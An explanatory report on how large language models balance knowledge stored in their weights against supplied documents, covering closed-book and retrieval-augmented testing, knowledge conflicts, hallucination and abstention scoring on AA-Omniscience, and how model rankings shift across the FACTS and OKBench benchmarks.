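# Stored Knowledge and Supplied Documents in Large Language Models: How Models Choose Between Them, and Why Rankings Change

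## Stored knowledge, supplied passages and how answers are scored

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. When it answers a factual question, it can draw on two sources. One is its weights, the billions of numbers that are adjusted during training and then stay fixed. The facts a model can produce from its weights, with no document in the prompt, are its *parametric knowledge*, or stored knowledge. The other source is the *context*, which is the text that a user or software such as a search assistant or document-reading tool has placed in the prompt. It might be a news article, a contract or a page of search results. The two sources usually agree, but when they contradict each other, models differ in which one their answers follow.

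### How facts get into the weights

Developers begin by training a network on a huge body of text to predict each token (a word or a fragment of one) from the tokens before it. Each prediction leads to a small adjustment of the weights. The words "The capital of Hungary is" nearly always continue with "Budapest", so a network that has processed many such sentences learns to give "Budapest" a high probability, and stores the fact as a by-product. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that next-token prediction may teach a model a good deal about the world, but that it favours plausible text, which isn't necessarily true. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains that spelling errors disappear as models grow because spelling follows patterns. It contrasts this with a pet's birthday, which can't be predicted from patterns, though a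 model that never stored the date can still generate one that looks right.

*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that how often a fact appears in the training text strongly predicts whether a model recalls it correctly, and that this link shows up early in training. But *LMEnt* (2025), which tracked facts over stretches of 20,000 training steps, found that models forgot about 5% of the facts that came up more than a thousand times in a stretch and learned about 8% of those that came up ten times or fewer. Model size matters too, and *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which the amount a model could store grew in proportion to its number of weights.

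This first stage produces a *base model*, which continues whatever text it receives. *Instruction tuning* then trains the base model on requests paired with good responses, so that it answers a question instead of, for example, adding more questions. A *reasoning model* is trained further to write out a long chain of thought before it answers. A *model family* is the set of models that one developer releases under one name, such as Claude, GPT, Gemini or Qwen. One family can contain all three types. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) tested base, instruction-tuned and reasoning versions of Mistral's Ministral-3 family.

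Testers find out what a model's weights store by asking it questions and supplying nothing else. Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, called this *closed-book* question answering, after exams that students sit without notes. They took T5, a Google model that had learned by filling in gaps in text, and trained it further on questions and answers without the documents that came with them. On TriviaQA, a test made up of quiz questions, the version with 220 million weights got 29.1% right and the version with 11 billion got 50.1%. The paper also notes that training doesn't guarantee that a model learns a particular fact, that nobody can directly correct or delete a fact afterwards, and that the model made up realistic-looking answers when it was unsure.

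### How a passage reaches the answer

Putting a passage in the prompt changes no weights. The model processes the passage and the question as one sequence of tokens, and the probability of each token in the answer depends on everything that came before it. Write $x$ for the question, $z$ for the passage and $y$ for the answer, made up of tokens $y_1, y_2, \ldots$ Without a passage, the model assigns the answer a probability $p_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $\theta$ stands for the weights. With one, it assigns

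$$p_\theta(y \mid x, z) = \prod_i p_\theta(y_i \mid x, z, y_1, \ldots, y_{i-1}).$$

Both expressions use the same weights $\theta$. If $z$ contains the words "Spain won the final", the network can in effect copy "Spain" into its answer, but the weights that do the copying also store whatever the network learned about football during training.

*Retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG) automates the choice of passage. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, introduced the name. They cut Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words, and a neural network turned each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers standing for its content. For each question, a companion network produced a vector as well, and the system picked out the handful of chunks whose vectors matched it best. It then joined each chunk to the question and passed the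 result to a model that wrote the answer. In one version of the system, the final probability was an average over the retrieved chunks, weighted by how well each one matched:

$$p(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{z \,\in\, \text{top-}k} p_\eta(z \mid x)\, p_\theta(y \mid x, z).$$

Here $p_\eta$ is the retriever's score and $k$ is the number of retrieved passages. Most current systems skip the averaging and put all the passages in one prompt.

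On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, RAG answered 44.5% correctly using a 400-million-weight model to write the answers, while the 11-billion-weight T5, working closed-book, answered 34.5% correctly. Lewis and colleagues could also update RAG by swapping in a newer copy of Wikipedia. The usual case for retrieval is still that knowledge in weights is expensive to update and hard to trace to a source, as *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) puts it.

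A model with retrieval still uses its stored knowledge. Lewis and colleagues found that their system correctly answered 11.8% of the Natural Questions items for which no retrieved chunk contained the answer. They also found that both sources contributed to a single book title. As the system wrote "The Sun Also Rises", one retrieved document strongly influenced the word "Sun", and then the influence of the documents evened out. The writing model could complete the title from its weights, and did so when they ran it without documents.

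A RAG system can fail because it fetched the wrong passage or because the model made poor use of the right one. To tell these apart, testers use an *oracle setting*, in which they give the model a passage known to contain the answer. *NanoKnow* (2026) tested a series of small open models, called nanochat, both with such a passage and without one (closed-book). Accuracy rose sharply for every model with the passage, but the relative gain was smaller for the larger models, which already answered more of the questions from their weights.

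*Grounding* is a stricter demand because the supplied text must support every claim in the answer. In the test that Jacovi and colleagues built, the prompt contains a document of up to 32,000 tokens and an instruction to use only that document, and a single unsupported claim fails the response. The model may not use outside knowledge even where it contradicts the document, so a fully grounded answer can be false.

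### One question, four cases

Suppose that in December 2026 someone asks a model which country holds the men's football World Cup. The answer is Spain, who beat Argentina, the champions since 2022, in the 2026 final. Fouilhé and colleagues use this example to show how stored facts expire. A model trained on text from after the final may have Spain in its weights, while an older model has Argentina. The retrieved passage could be a report of the final or a 2023 article that describes Argentina as champions.

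| Answer in the weights | Answer in the passage | Result of always following the passage | Result of always answering from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain (right) | Spain (right) | Right | Right |
| Spain (right) | Argentina (wrong) | **Wrong** | Right |
| Argentina (wrong) | Spain (right) | Right | **Wrong** |
| Argentina (wrong) | Argentina (wrong) | Wrong | Wrong |

Always following the passage gives a wrong answer when the article is outdated but the model's memory is correct, and always answering from memory fails in the reverse case. If both sources give the same wrong answer, Argentina, neither rule helps, and there is no disagreement between them to indicate an error. The model could avoid the error only by searching again or declining to answer.

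A model can't distinguish the two middle rows from the conflict alone, because in both the weights favour one country and the passage names another. Evidence about the sources, such as the article's date or publisher, could distinguish them. In their survey *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024) give two main causes of such contradictions. One is that the world changes after training ends, which is a reason to follow the passage. The other is that people plant false text in web pages and conversations, so a model also has reason to distrust the passage.

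The kind of fact matters as well. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2025) distinguishes static facts, which never change, from temporal facts, which change over time, and disputable facts, which depend on the point of view. A passage that contradicts a stored date of birth deserves more suspicion than one that contradicts a stored World Cup holder. The task can override all of this. If the user wants a summary of the 2023 article, the model should write "Argentina". If a model is grading other people's answers, blindly following the context can be particularly harmful, according to *Task Matters* (2025).

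### Two meanings of "tradeoff", three kinds of conflict

Researchers use the word "tradeoff" between memory and context in two easily confused senses. One is the choice a model makes on a single question, such as whether to answer Spain or Argentina. The other is a difference between models. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, observe that models which summarise a document well may be poor at answering from memory, and the reverse, which is why rankings change when testers supply documents. Testers need questions on which the two sources disagree to measure the choice, but they can measure the difference between models with a recall test and a reading test that contain no disagreement. A model could score well on both tests and still follow the wrong source when its memory and the document conflict. Uneven scores also do not show that getting better at reading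 makes a model worse at recall, because only training experiments could support that claim.

Contradictions also come in more than one form. Xu and colleagues distinguish three:

- *Context-memory conflict*: a passage contradicts what the model has stored.
- *Inter-context conflict*: two passages in the same prompt contradict each other.
- *Intra-memory conflict*: the stored knowledge is inconsistent, so the model gives different answers to different wordings of one question.

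This report is about context-memory conflict, in which a supplied passage contradicts the model's closed-book answer, and "knowledge conflict" on its own refers to this type. The other types matter here mainly because they make it harder to measure. Search results often contradict each other, and *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026), which tested seven models on 5,781 such cases, found that they consistently favoured whichever evidence came earlier. The effect of passage order can therefore be mistaken for a preference about sources. Intra-memory conflict, which *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) traces mainly to contradictions in the training data, complicates measurement in a different way. If a model's closed-book answer changes with the wording of the question, there is no single stored answer for a passage to contradict.

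### Scoring the answers

Many factual tests grade answers as correct, incorrect or not attempted, the three grades used in OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024). A second language model usually grades each answer by comparing it with a reference. The rules are strict about hedging. If a question asks who scored a goal, an answer that names the right player but adds that another may also have scored counts as incorrect.

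Suppose a model faces 100 questions, gets 50 right, gets 30 wrong and declines 20.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | right ÷ all questions | 50 ÷ 100 = 50% |
| Attempted accuracy | right ÷ (right + wrong) | 50 ÷ 80 = 62.5% |
| Abstention rate | declined ÷ all questions | 20 ÷ 100 = 20% |
| Hallucination rate | wrong ÷ all responses that were not right | 30 ÷ 50 = 60% |

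Scoring by accuracy alone rewards guessing, since a guess is sometimes right and "I don't know" never is. Among OpenAI's 2025 models, o3 had higher accuracy than GPT-5 on Cheng and colleagues' closed-book test, 57.0% against 55.7%. But GPT-5 declined 13.3% of the questions and o3 only 1.9%, and GPT-5 was more accurate on the questions it attempted, 64.3% against 58.2%.

The formula for the hallucination rate in the table comes from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a closed-book benchmark by the testing company Artificial Analysis, which also counts partly correct answers among those that were not right. The rate measures how often a model answers wrongly when it lacks the right answer, so a model that is rarely wrong can still have a high rate. A model with 90 right answers, 8 wrong and 2 declined has a hallucination rate of 80%, although only 8% of its responses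 were wrong. OpenAI uses the same name for wrong answers as a share of *all* questions, which is 30% for the model in the table. On SimpleQA, OpenAI reports 26% for its gpt-5-thinking-mini and 75% for the older o4-mini, and the AA-Omniscience formula turns the same results into about 33% and 99%. *AA-Omniscience* also includes an index that subtracts wrong answers from right ones, per 100 questions. The model in the table would score 20, and a model that declined everything would score 0.

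These measures all compare an answer with the truth, while the *follow rate* compares it with the passage. Testers first ask a question closed-book and record the answer, then ask it again with a passage that supports a different answer. If a model faces 40 such conflicts and gives the passage's answer in 28, its follow rate is 70%. Whether 70% is good depends on whether those 28 answers were corrections from true passages or errors from false ones.

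Leaving out the closed-book step can make a model that doesn't know the answers look strongly inclined to follow the passage. Fouilhé and colleagues found that the smaller models in Pythia, an older open family, could not name any of the book authors in their test, even when nothing in the prompt contradicted the answer. Such models rarely give a stored answer under conflict because they have none. When the closed-book step is included, each model's own answers determine which questions count as conflicts, so the follow rates of two models are usually based on different sets of questions.

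## What models know without documents

The result of a closed-book test depends on which questions the testers pick. If the questions are easy, most models score near the top. If a question has two defensible answers, or an answer that changes from year to year, the grader will mark good responses wrong. Test builders therefore look for hard questions with one short answer that doesn't change. OpenAI wrote SimpleQA with such questions in 2024, and a year later Google researchers published SimpleQA Verified, a set of 1,000 SimpleQA questions with duplicates and doubtful reference answers removed. FACTS Parametric, the closed-book test from Cheng and colleagues, also consists of short factual questions. Jackson and colleagues wanted to avoid trivia, so they built AA-Omniscience around facts that people need at work.

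### Building and scoring AA-Omniscience

The original version has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business; health; law; software engineering; the humanities and social sciences; and science, engineering and mathematics. These domains accounted for 44% of US wages in 2024. An automated agent drafts each question from an authoritative publication, then revises or discards it. The draft "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many correct answers, so the agent narrowed it to a 2020 Privy Council case. It discarded a question about the date of the last change to the Python 3.13 documentation, because someone can know Python well without knowing that date.

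Jackson and colleagues also ran the questions on models from many laboratories and used the results to keep the set difficult. Scores are therefore low partly by design, and a model that gets 40% right may still know far more than 40% of what a lawyer or an engineer uses in a normal week.

Under the prompt, the model should answer only if it is confident, and abstaining is better than giving a wrong answer. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The answer "24.8" is correct, "25" is partly correct because it lacks the decimal, and "28.0" is incorrect. If the model replies that it would need to check a table, the question counts as not attempted.

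With $c$ correct answers, $p$ partly correct, $i$ incorrect and $a$ abstentions, the headline score is

$$\text{Index} = 100 \cdot \frac{c - i}{c + p + i + a}.$$

Suppose a model's best answer to a question has probability $q$ of being right. Answering earns $q - (1 - q) = 2q - 1$ points on average, and abstaining earns zero, so to maximize its expected score the model should answer whenever its answer is more likely right than wrong.

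The index, the accuracy $A$ and the benchmark's own hallucination rate $H$ are tied together. Writing $A$ and $H$ as fractions,

$$\text{Index} = 100\,\bigl[A - H(1 - A)\bigr],$$

so any two of the three figures give the third. This is useful because published summaries often leave one out.

### The launch results of November 2025

Artificial Analysis (2025) announced the benchmark on 16 November 2025, with results for 36 models. Only three scored above zero, so a program that declined every question would have ranked fourth. xAI's Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting tied for the highest accuracy at 39%, but their hallucination rates were 64% and 81% respectively. Under the formula, Grok 4 scores about 0 and GPT-5 about −10.

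Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus had slightly lower accuracy, 36%, but the highest index, 4.8, because it declined to answer more of the questions it would have got wrong. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model from the same company, gave fewer than half as many right answers as GPT-5 but scored higher because it abstained more often. It answered 16% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 26%, which works out to an index of about −6.

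General ability was a poor predictor of these scores. Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model from 2024, beat Kimi K2 Thinking and Grok 4 Fast on the index, although both of those models do better on broad capability tests. The ranking also varied by subject, with models from three different laboratories leading across the six domains.

Google's Gemini 3 Pro then took first place in a different way. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that it scored an index of 13, with 54% accuracy and a hallucination rate of 88%. It nearly always gave a wrong answer when it lacked the right one, but it still led because it had the right answer much more often than its rivals. Another DeepLearning.AI article, *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning*, gives a hallucination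 rate of 48% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. At the end of 2025, one could fairly have said that Gemini models were more likely than Claude models to guess when they didn't know an answer.

### Gemini and Claude change places

A year later, that description no longer fits. On Artificial Analysis' late-2026 leaderboard, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. Carbon has the best overall score (the index, now called "net score"), at 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 at 48 and Fable 5.1 at 46. Neither Claude Fable 5.2 nor GPT-6.2, both released in November 2026, is among the leaders listed for any of these measures.

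The table gives the results per 100 questions, rounded. Where the published figures leave a gap, the formula above fills it.

| Model | Version of the test | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 1 | 16 | 22 | 62 | 26% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 1 | 36 | 31 | 33 | 49% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 1 | 39 | 49 | 12 | 81% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 | 54 | 40 | 6 | 88% |
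| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 | 67 | 24 | 9 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | 59 | 5 | 37 | 11% |

The two versions of the test use different questions. Version 1.1 has 3,000, according to *Intelligence Benchmarking*, Artificial Analysis' description of its methods. The company removed questions that had become too easy and 600 that it had published, added new ones, and corrected others that were ambiguous or mistaken. It also changed the grading model, and it warns that scores from the two versions are not directly comparable. Most models score lower on the new version. However, Fable 5.1 was tested on both, and its hallucination rate barely changed. One model is limited evidence, but this result makes it unlikely that new questions alone explain a fall from 88% to 11% or 4% between Gemini generations.

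Gemini improved however one counts the change. Gemini 3 Pro gave about 40 wrong answers per 100 questions, and Gemini 4 Carbon gives about 5. Carbon's accuracy is also a little higher, so it didn't give up right answers to avoid wrong ones. Argon probably did give up some right answers. Its hallucination rate is 4% and it isn't among the top three on net score, so its accuracy can't be much above 48%. It must leave about half of the questions unanswered or only partly answered, quite possibly including some it would have got right.

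The change in Claude is harder to interpret because the hallucination rate rose almost threefold from Claude 4.5 Haiku to Fable 5.1, while wrong answers rose only from 22 to 24 per 100 questions. The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly, and Fable 5.1 had far fewer of those questions. When Fable 5.1 gave a definite answer, it was right about three times in four, whereas more than half of Haiku's definite answers were wrong. Claude models do abstain less often than before. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of the questions, against 87.8% for Claude Opus 5. Fable 5.1 had both more right answers and more wrong ones than the earlier Fable 5, and these cancelled out in the index.

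The shift inside the Claude family was gradual. *Bigger models are not the way*, a personal blog post (arrowtsx, June 2026), cited a hallucination rate of 36% for Claude Opus 4.8 from the public board. When Opus 5 followed, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reported that it answered more often when uncertain and hallucinated at a higher rate as a result.

Hallucination rates have also fallen for OpenAI's models, though later. The blog post gives GPT-5.5 a rate of 86%, no better than GPT-5, and the DeepLearning.AI article *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards for coding, visual puzzles* likewise reports that the model had trouble separating what it knew from what it didn't. On a later leaderboard for version 1, Artificial Analysis ranks GPT-6 Astra first with an index of 44. Its accuracy was at most about 65%, which under the formula implies a hallucination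 rate of roughly 60% or lower.

Differences of a few points between models deserve little weight. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* reported a hallucination rate of 55% for Fable 5 at its launch in June, while Artificial Analysis reported 63.6% for the same model in September. Between those dates, Artificial Analysis (2026) updated several of its tests, including AA-Omniscience, and improved the grading, which may explain some of the gap. Fable 5's results also include answers from Opus 4.8, because Anthropic sends requests that trip its safety filters to that model. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that this happened on 9% of the AA-Omniscience questions.

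### Size and abstention

The arrowtsx post argues that making models larger makes them hallucinate more, mainly by comparing two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion weights and a hallucination rate of 94%, and GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion weights and a rate of 28%. This comparison can't establish that size is the cause, because the models come from different companies that also trained them differently. In its note on Fable 5, Artificial Analysis reported a strong relationship between size and *accuracy* among open-weight models, and took Fable 5's high accuracy as a hint that it is larger than Anthropic's earlier public models.

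A model's tendency to abstain when it doesn't know an answer appears to be separate from how much it knows. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, has the lowest hallucination rate on the later version 1 board, 1%, which it could reach by declining almost every question it couldn't answer. Gemini went from one of the highest rates to the lowest in about a year while its accuracy stayed high. Developers can evidently change how readily a model answers without a matching change in its stored knowledge, so a model family's abstention record from one year is weak evidence about its next release.

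### Stored facts that a model fails to produce

Accuracy on these tests doesn't distinguish between facts that are missing from a model's weights and facts that are stored there but that the question failed to bring out.

Older work mostly assumed the first explanation. In 2023 Mallen and colleagues, in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, introduced PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions generated from Wikidata. They measured each subject's popularity by its Wikipedia page views and found that it was a good predictor of whether a model would answer correctly. Larger models of that period improved mainly on popular subjects, while retrieved passages helped most with obscure ones. Researchers usually took the popularity effect to mean that models lacked the capacity to store rare facts. Those who later planted contradictions in prompts often took their questions from PopQA, because popularity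 is a rough guide to how well a model knows a fact.

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) at Google Research and the Technion in Israel tested that reading on models from 2025. To separate storage from recall, they asked ten different questions about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia articles.

The researchers tested whether a model had stored a fact by recreating the conditions under which it had probably learned it. They gave the model the article up to just before the answer, about 116 words on average, and had it continue the text. For example, they might cut an article on the band Oasis just before the name of the Boardwalk, the club where the band played its first gig. Because models trained to answer questions don't always continue a text as expected, a second version replaced the last sentence with a direct question. The researchers drew eight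 responses to each version and counted the fact as *encoded* if more than half of the gradable responses to at least one version were right. They switched off thinking for this step so that a model couldn't infer a fact it hadn't stored.

To test recall, they removed the article text and asked four questions about each fact. Two differently worded questions followed the article's order (where did Oasis play their first gig?), and two reversed it (which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk?). They counted a model as knowing the fact only if it answered all four correctly.

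In a study of 13 models and about 4.5 million responses, the strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had encoded 95 to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall between a quarter and a third of all the facts without thinking, and 11 or 12% with thinking.

Among Google's open Gemma 3 models, the share of facts that a model had not stored fell from 85% with 1 billion weights to 23% with 27 billion. But the larger models failed to recall many of the additional facts they stored, and recall failures rose to as much as 40% of all facts when the models answered without thinking. Calderon and colleagues conclude that scale mainly increases how much a model stores and does less to improve recall.

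Popularity affects what Gemini 3 Pro can recall more than what it has stored. The model had encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed fifth, a gap of 5 points. Among the facts it had encoded, it recalled 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the rare ones, a gap of 21 points. So popularity, the predictor PopQA identified, still works on recent models, but for the largest of them the reason seems to have changed from whether a fact is stored to whether the model can recall it.

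GPT-5 also recalled more of its encoded facts when the question followed the order of the article (82.9%) than when it reversed that order (74%). When the researchers offered multiple-choice answers, the reverse questions were no harder than the others. The models could pick "Oasis" from a list even when they couldn't produce the name unaided, so the link must exist in some form in the weights.

The sizes of these gaps depend partly on the definitions. A fact counts as encoded after one success in two attempts, but as known only after four out of four, so even occasional random slips would produce some shortfall. GPT-5's score of 82.9% on forward questions alone suggests that the shortfall is real but smaller than the headline figure implies. A hundred words of context can also make an answer easier to guess. The researchers tried to select facts that the preceding text wouldn't give away,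 but they relied on a language model to do so. Wikipedia is also an especially favorable source, since nearly every developer trains on it, so these results don't show that the same models had stored 95% of the specialist facts in AA-Omniscience.

### What thinking recovers

Thinking recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that reasoning models had encoded but couldn't recall directly, compared with 5 to 20% of the facts they hadn't encoded. The gains were largest where direct recall was weakest. Gemini 3 Pro gained 20 points on rare facts and 11 on popular ones, and GPT-5 gained 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on forward ones.

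It isn't obvious why thinking should help with a question like the one about Oasis, which requires no deduction. Calderon and colleagues favor the explanation that the extra text leads the model to the stored fact, much as going over the circumstances can bring a forgotten name to a person's mind. They reject the idea that thinking merely varies the answers, so that one of them is more likely to be right by luck, because the models became more consistent with thinking switched on. They also consider it less likely that the model infers the fact from related ones, since each fact takes a single step, though they grant that inference would also work better for encoded facts.

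A closed-book score therefore applies only to a model at a particular setting. The same model can answer a question incorrectly with thinking off and correctly with thinking on. If an experimenter records a model's "stored answer" in one mode and then tests it against a contradicting passage in the other, the recorded answer may differ from the one the model would give in the second mode without the passage.

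### When a passage enters the prompt

The storage test isn't strictly closed-book. The article text in the prompt never contains the answer, yet models given that text produced facts that they missed without it. A retrieved page could likewise help a model either by supplying the answer or by prompting recall of something already in the weights, and a tester who sees only that accuracy went up would credit the page in both cases. This may partly explain why the RAG system of Lewis and colleagues got some questions right when none of its retrieved chunks contained the answer.

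Results on abstention are just as hard to extend to questions that come with documents. Suppose Gemini 4 Carbon declines a question and Fable 5.1 answers it wrongly, and then both get a passage whose answer differs from Fable 5.1's. Carbon might adopt the passage's answer because it has none of its own, or it might still decline because one source is not enough for it to answer. Fable 5.1 might drop its original answer or repeat it. The AA-Omniscience scores are compatible with all four outcomes.

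Jackson and colleagues suggest that models like Claude 4.5 Haiku, which know less but abstain readily, may suit systems with search tools because they would search instead of guessing. But they add that a model needs some knowledge of a field's terms and acronyms to search it well. Both suggestions are plausible, but AA-Omniscience can't test either because it gives models no tools. A model that searches at the right moment must also use what it finds, and its accuracy and hallucination rate without documents don't measure how it will treat a page that contradicts its stored knowledge.

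## How the ranking of models changes when documents are supplied

Testers have to score the same models with and without documents to learn whether the models that know the most also do best with documents. The FACTS suite, which Google researchers released with the competition platform Kaggle in December 2025, allows this comparison for 15 leading models of that year. One of its four tests uses images. The other three use text and require the model to answer from its weights, the web and a document in the prompt, respectively.

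### Three tests from the FACTS suite

The closed-book test, FACTS Parametric, has 2,104 questions on the less common of the subjects that many people look up. A typical question is who played harmonica on the theme song of the television series *The Rockford Files*. Wikipedia contains every answer, so nearly every large model has had the chance to learn them. The main score is the share of questions a model answers correctly.

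FACTS Search gives the model a web search tool and 1,884 questions, most of which take several steps. To answer one of them, the model has to identify three boxers from their Olympic records and then add up their birth years. All the models use the same search engine, Brave, so a company that owns a search engine gains no advantage from it. The models averaged between three and five searches per question.

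FACTS Grounding uses the same documents and requests as the grounding test that Jacovi and colleagues built, and a response still fails if it contains one unsupported claim. Two new judge models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, check each response separately. They also fail responses that the document supports but that don't help the user, such as replying only that a company faced challenges when the user asked why its revenue fell.

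Cheng and colleagues scored all 15 models on each test. The table shows eight of them, with each model's rank among the 15 in brackets. Most of these scores have a 95% margin of error of about two points.

| Model | Parametric (%) | Search (%) | Grounding (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4 (1) | 83.8 (1) | 69.0 (4) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2 (2) | 63.9 (13) | 74.2 (1) |
| Grok 4 | 58.6 (3) | 75.3 (3) | 54.7 (10) |
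| o3 | 57.1 (4) | 74.8 (4) | 36.2 (14) |
| GPT-5 | 55.8 (5) | 77.7 (2) | 69.6 (3) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.7 (9) | 60.0 (15) | 69.9 (2) |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 30.6 (10) | 73.2 (6) | 62.1 (5) |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0 (14) | 67.9 (7) | 58.3 (7) |

From memory, o3 beat Claude 4.5 Opus by 26 points. With a search tool the two were almost level, and with a supplied document Claude led by 26 points. GPT-5 mini answered only about one question in six correctly from memory, but with search it did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had ranked second from memory.

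The order of two generations in one model family also depended on the test. Google DeepMind's launch announcement, *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025), reports that Gemini 3 Pro's error rate was 55% lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro's on Search and 35% lower on Parametric. But Gemini 3 Pro scored five points lower on Grounding. GPT-5.1 scored 13 to 20 points below GPT-5 on all three tests. A difference in thinking settings could cause a drop that broad, so the lower scores are weak evidence that GPT-5.1 stored less knowledge than GPT-5.

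By 25 March 2026 the Kaggle board had new leaders, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026). Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was first on Parametric, with 78.9%, and on Search, with 85.6%. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was first on Grounding, with 76.2%. Again, the model that scored highest from memory did not score highest with a supplied document. These rankings predate Gemini 4, GPT-6 and the Claude Fable models.

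### How far the rankings agree

Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree. It is 1 if the rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 if a model's place in one doesn't help predict its place in the other.

Take Parametric and Search. The first step is to subtract each model's rank on one test from its rank on the other. Gemini 2.5 Pro is 2nd and 13th, a difference of 11 places. GPT-5.1, GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast each move 7 places, and GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 4.5 Sonnet each move 6. Claude 4.5 Opus and Claude 4 Sonnet move 4, GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 Opus move 3, and o4-mini moves 2. Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and o3 don't move. The next step is to square these differences and add them up:

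$$121 + 3 \times 49 + 3 \times 36 + 2 \times 16 + 2 \times 9 + 4 = 430.$$

With $d_i$ for the difference in ranks of model $i$ and $n$ for the number of models, the correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 430}{15 \times 224} \approx 0.23.$$

The same steps give 0.28 for Parametric and Grounding, and 0.04 for Search and Grounding. Oddly, the lowest figure is for the two tests in which the model works from text in its prompt.

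All three numbers are very uncertain because they are based on only 15 models. An approximate 95% interval is −0.3 to 0.7 for the 0.23 figure and about −0.5 to 0.5 for the 0.04 figure. These intervals also assume that the models are independent, but all 15 come from four companies. The data make a close match between the rankings unlikely, but they can't distinguish a moderate correlation from none.

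Removing one or two models can also change the correlations substantially. Without Gemini 2.5 Pro, the correlation between Parametric and Search rises from 0.23 to 0.40. Without Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the correlation between Search and Grounding rises from 0.04 to 0.54. These two models, which are from the same generation, ranked near the top on Grounding and near the bottom on Search, so they account for most of the apparent lack of relation between those tests. An inconsistency in the published figures has much less effect. Cheng and colleagues give Claude 4.5 Sonnet a search score of 74.5% in one place and 69.8% in another, but the correlation between Parametric and Search is 0.23 or 0.24 depending on which score is used.

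### The same questions with and without the article

FACTS uses different questions for each test, so a model's rank can change because of the documents or because of the questions. In *OKBench*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) used the same questions with and without documents. Their program collects the past day's news articles, has GPT-4.1 write multiple-choice questions about them, and runs a second check to discard unclear ones. A day's set of about 2,000 questions costs roughly $4. They tested 26 models on the 2,350 questions from 22 March 2025, first with the question alone and then in an oracle setting, with the source article in the prompt. They also gave 24 of the models an open-ended version, in which the correct answer is a short phrase from the article. None of the models is newer than early 2025, so the individual scores are out of date.

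| Model | Multiple choice, no article (%) | Multiple choice, with article (%) | Open-ended, no article (%) | Open-ended, with article (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 26.6 | 55.1 | 2.8 | 74.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 42.9 | 91.6 | 5.2 | 86.6 |
| Phi-4-mini | 43.6 | 93.6 | 9.0 | 75.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 44.2 | 94.1 | 10.5 | 86.1 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 54.0 | 96.2 | 17.2 | 89.8 |
| o1-mini | 32.4 | 96.3 | 4.4 | 88.3 |
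| GPT-4o | 60.0 | 96.6 | 17.7 | 91.8 |

Random guessing would score 25% on the multiple-choice version. Models do better than that on yesterday's news partly because many stories had been running for months. Some questions also weren't really about news. Human annotators checked 200 questions from a later day and judged only 66% to be both clear and fresh. One rejected question from the March set asked when the boxer George Foreman was born.

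With the article, every model with more than about one billion weights scored between 90% and 97% on multiple choice, and the three smallest scored between 55% and 59%. On the open-ended version, the best score was nearly seven times the worst without the article, but only 1.3 times the worst with it. The gap in percentage points widened from 15 to 22, because nearly every model scored close to zero without the article.

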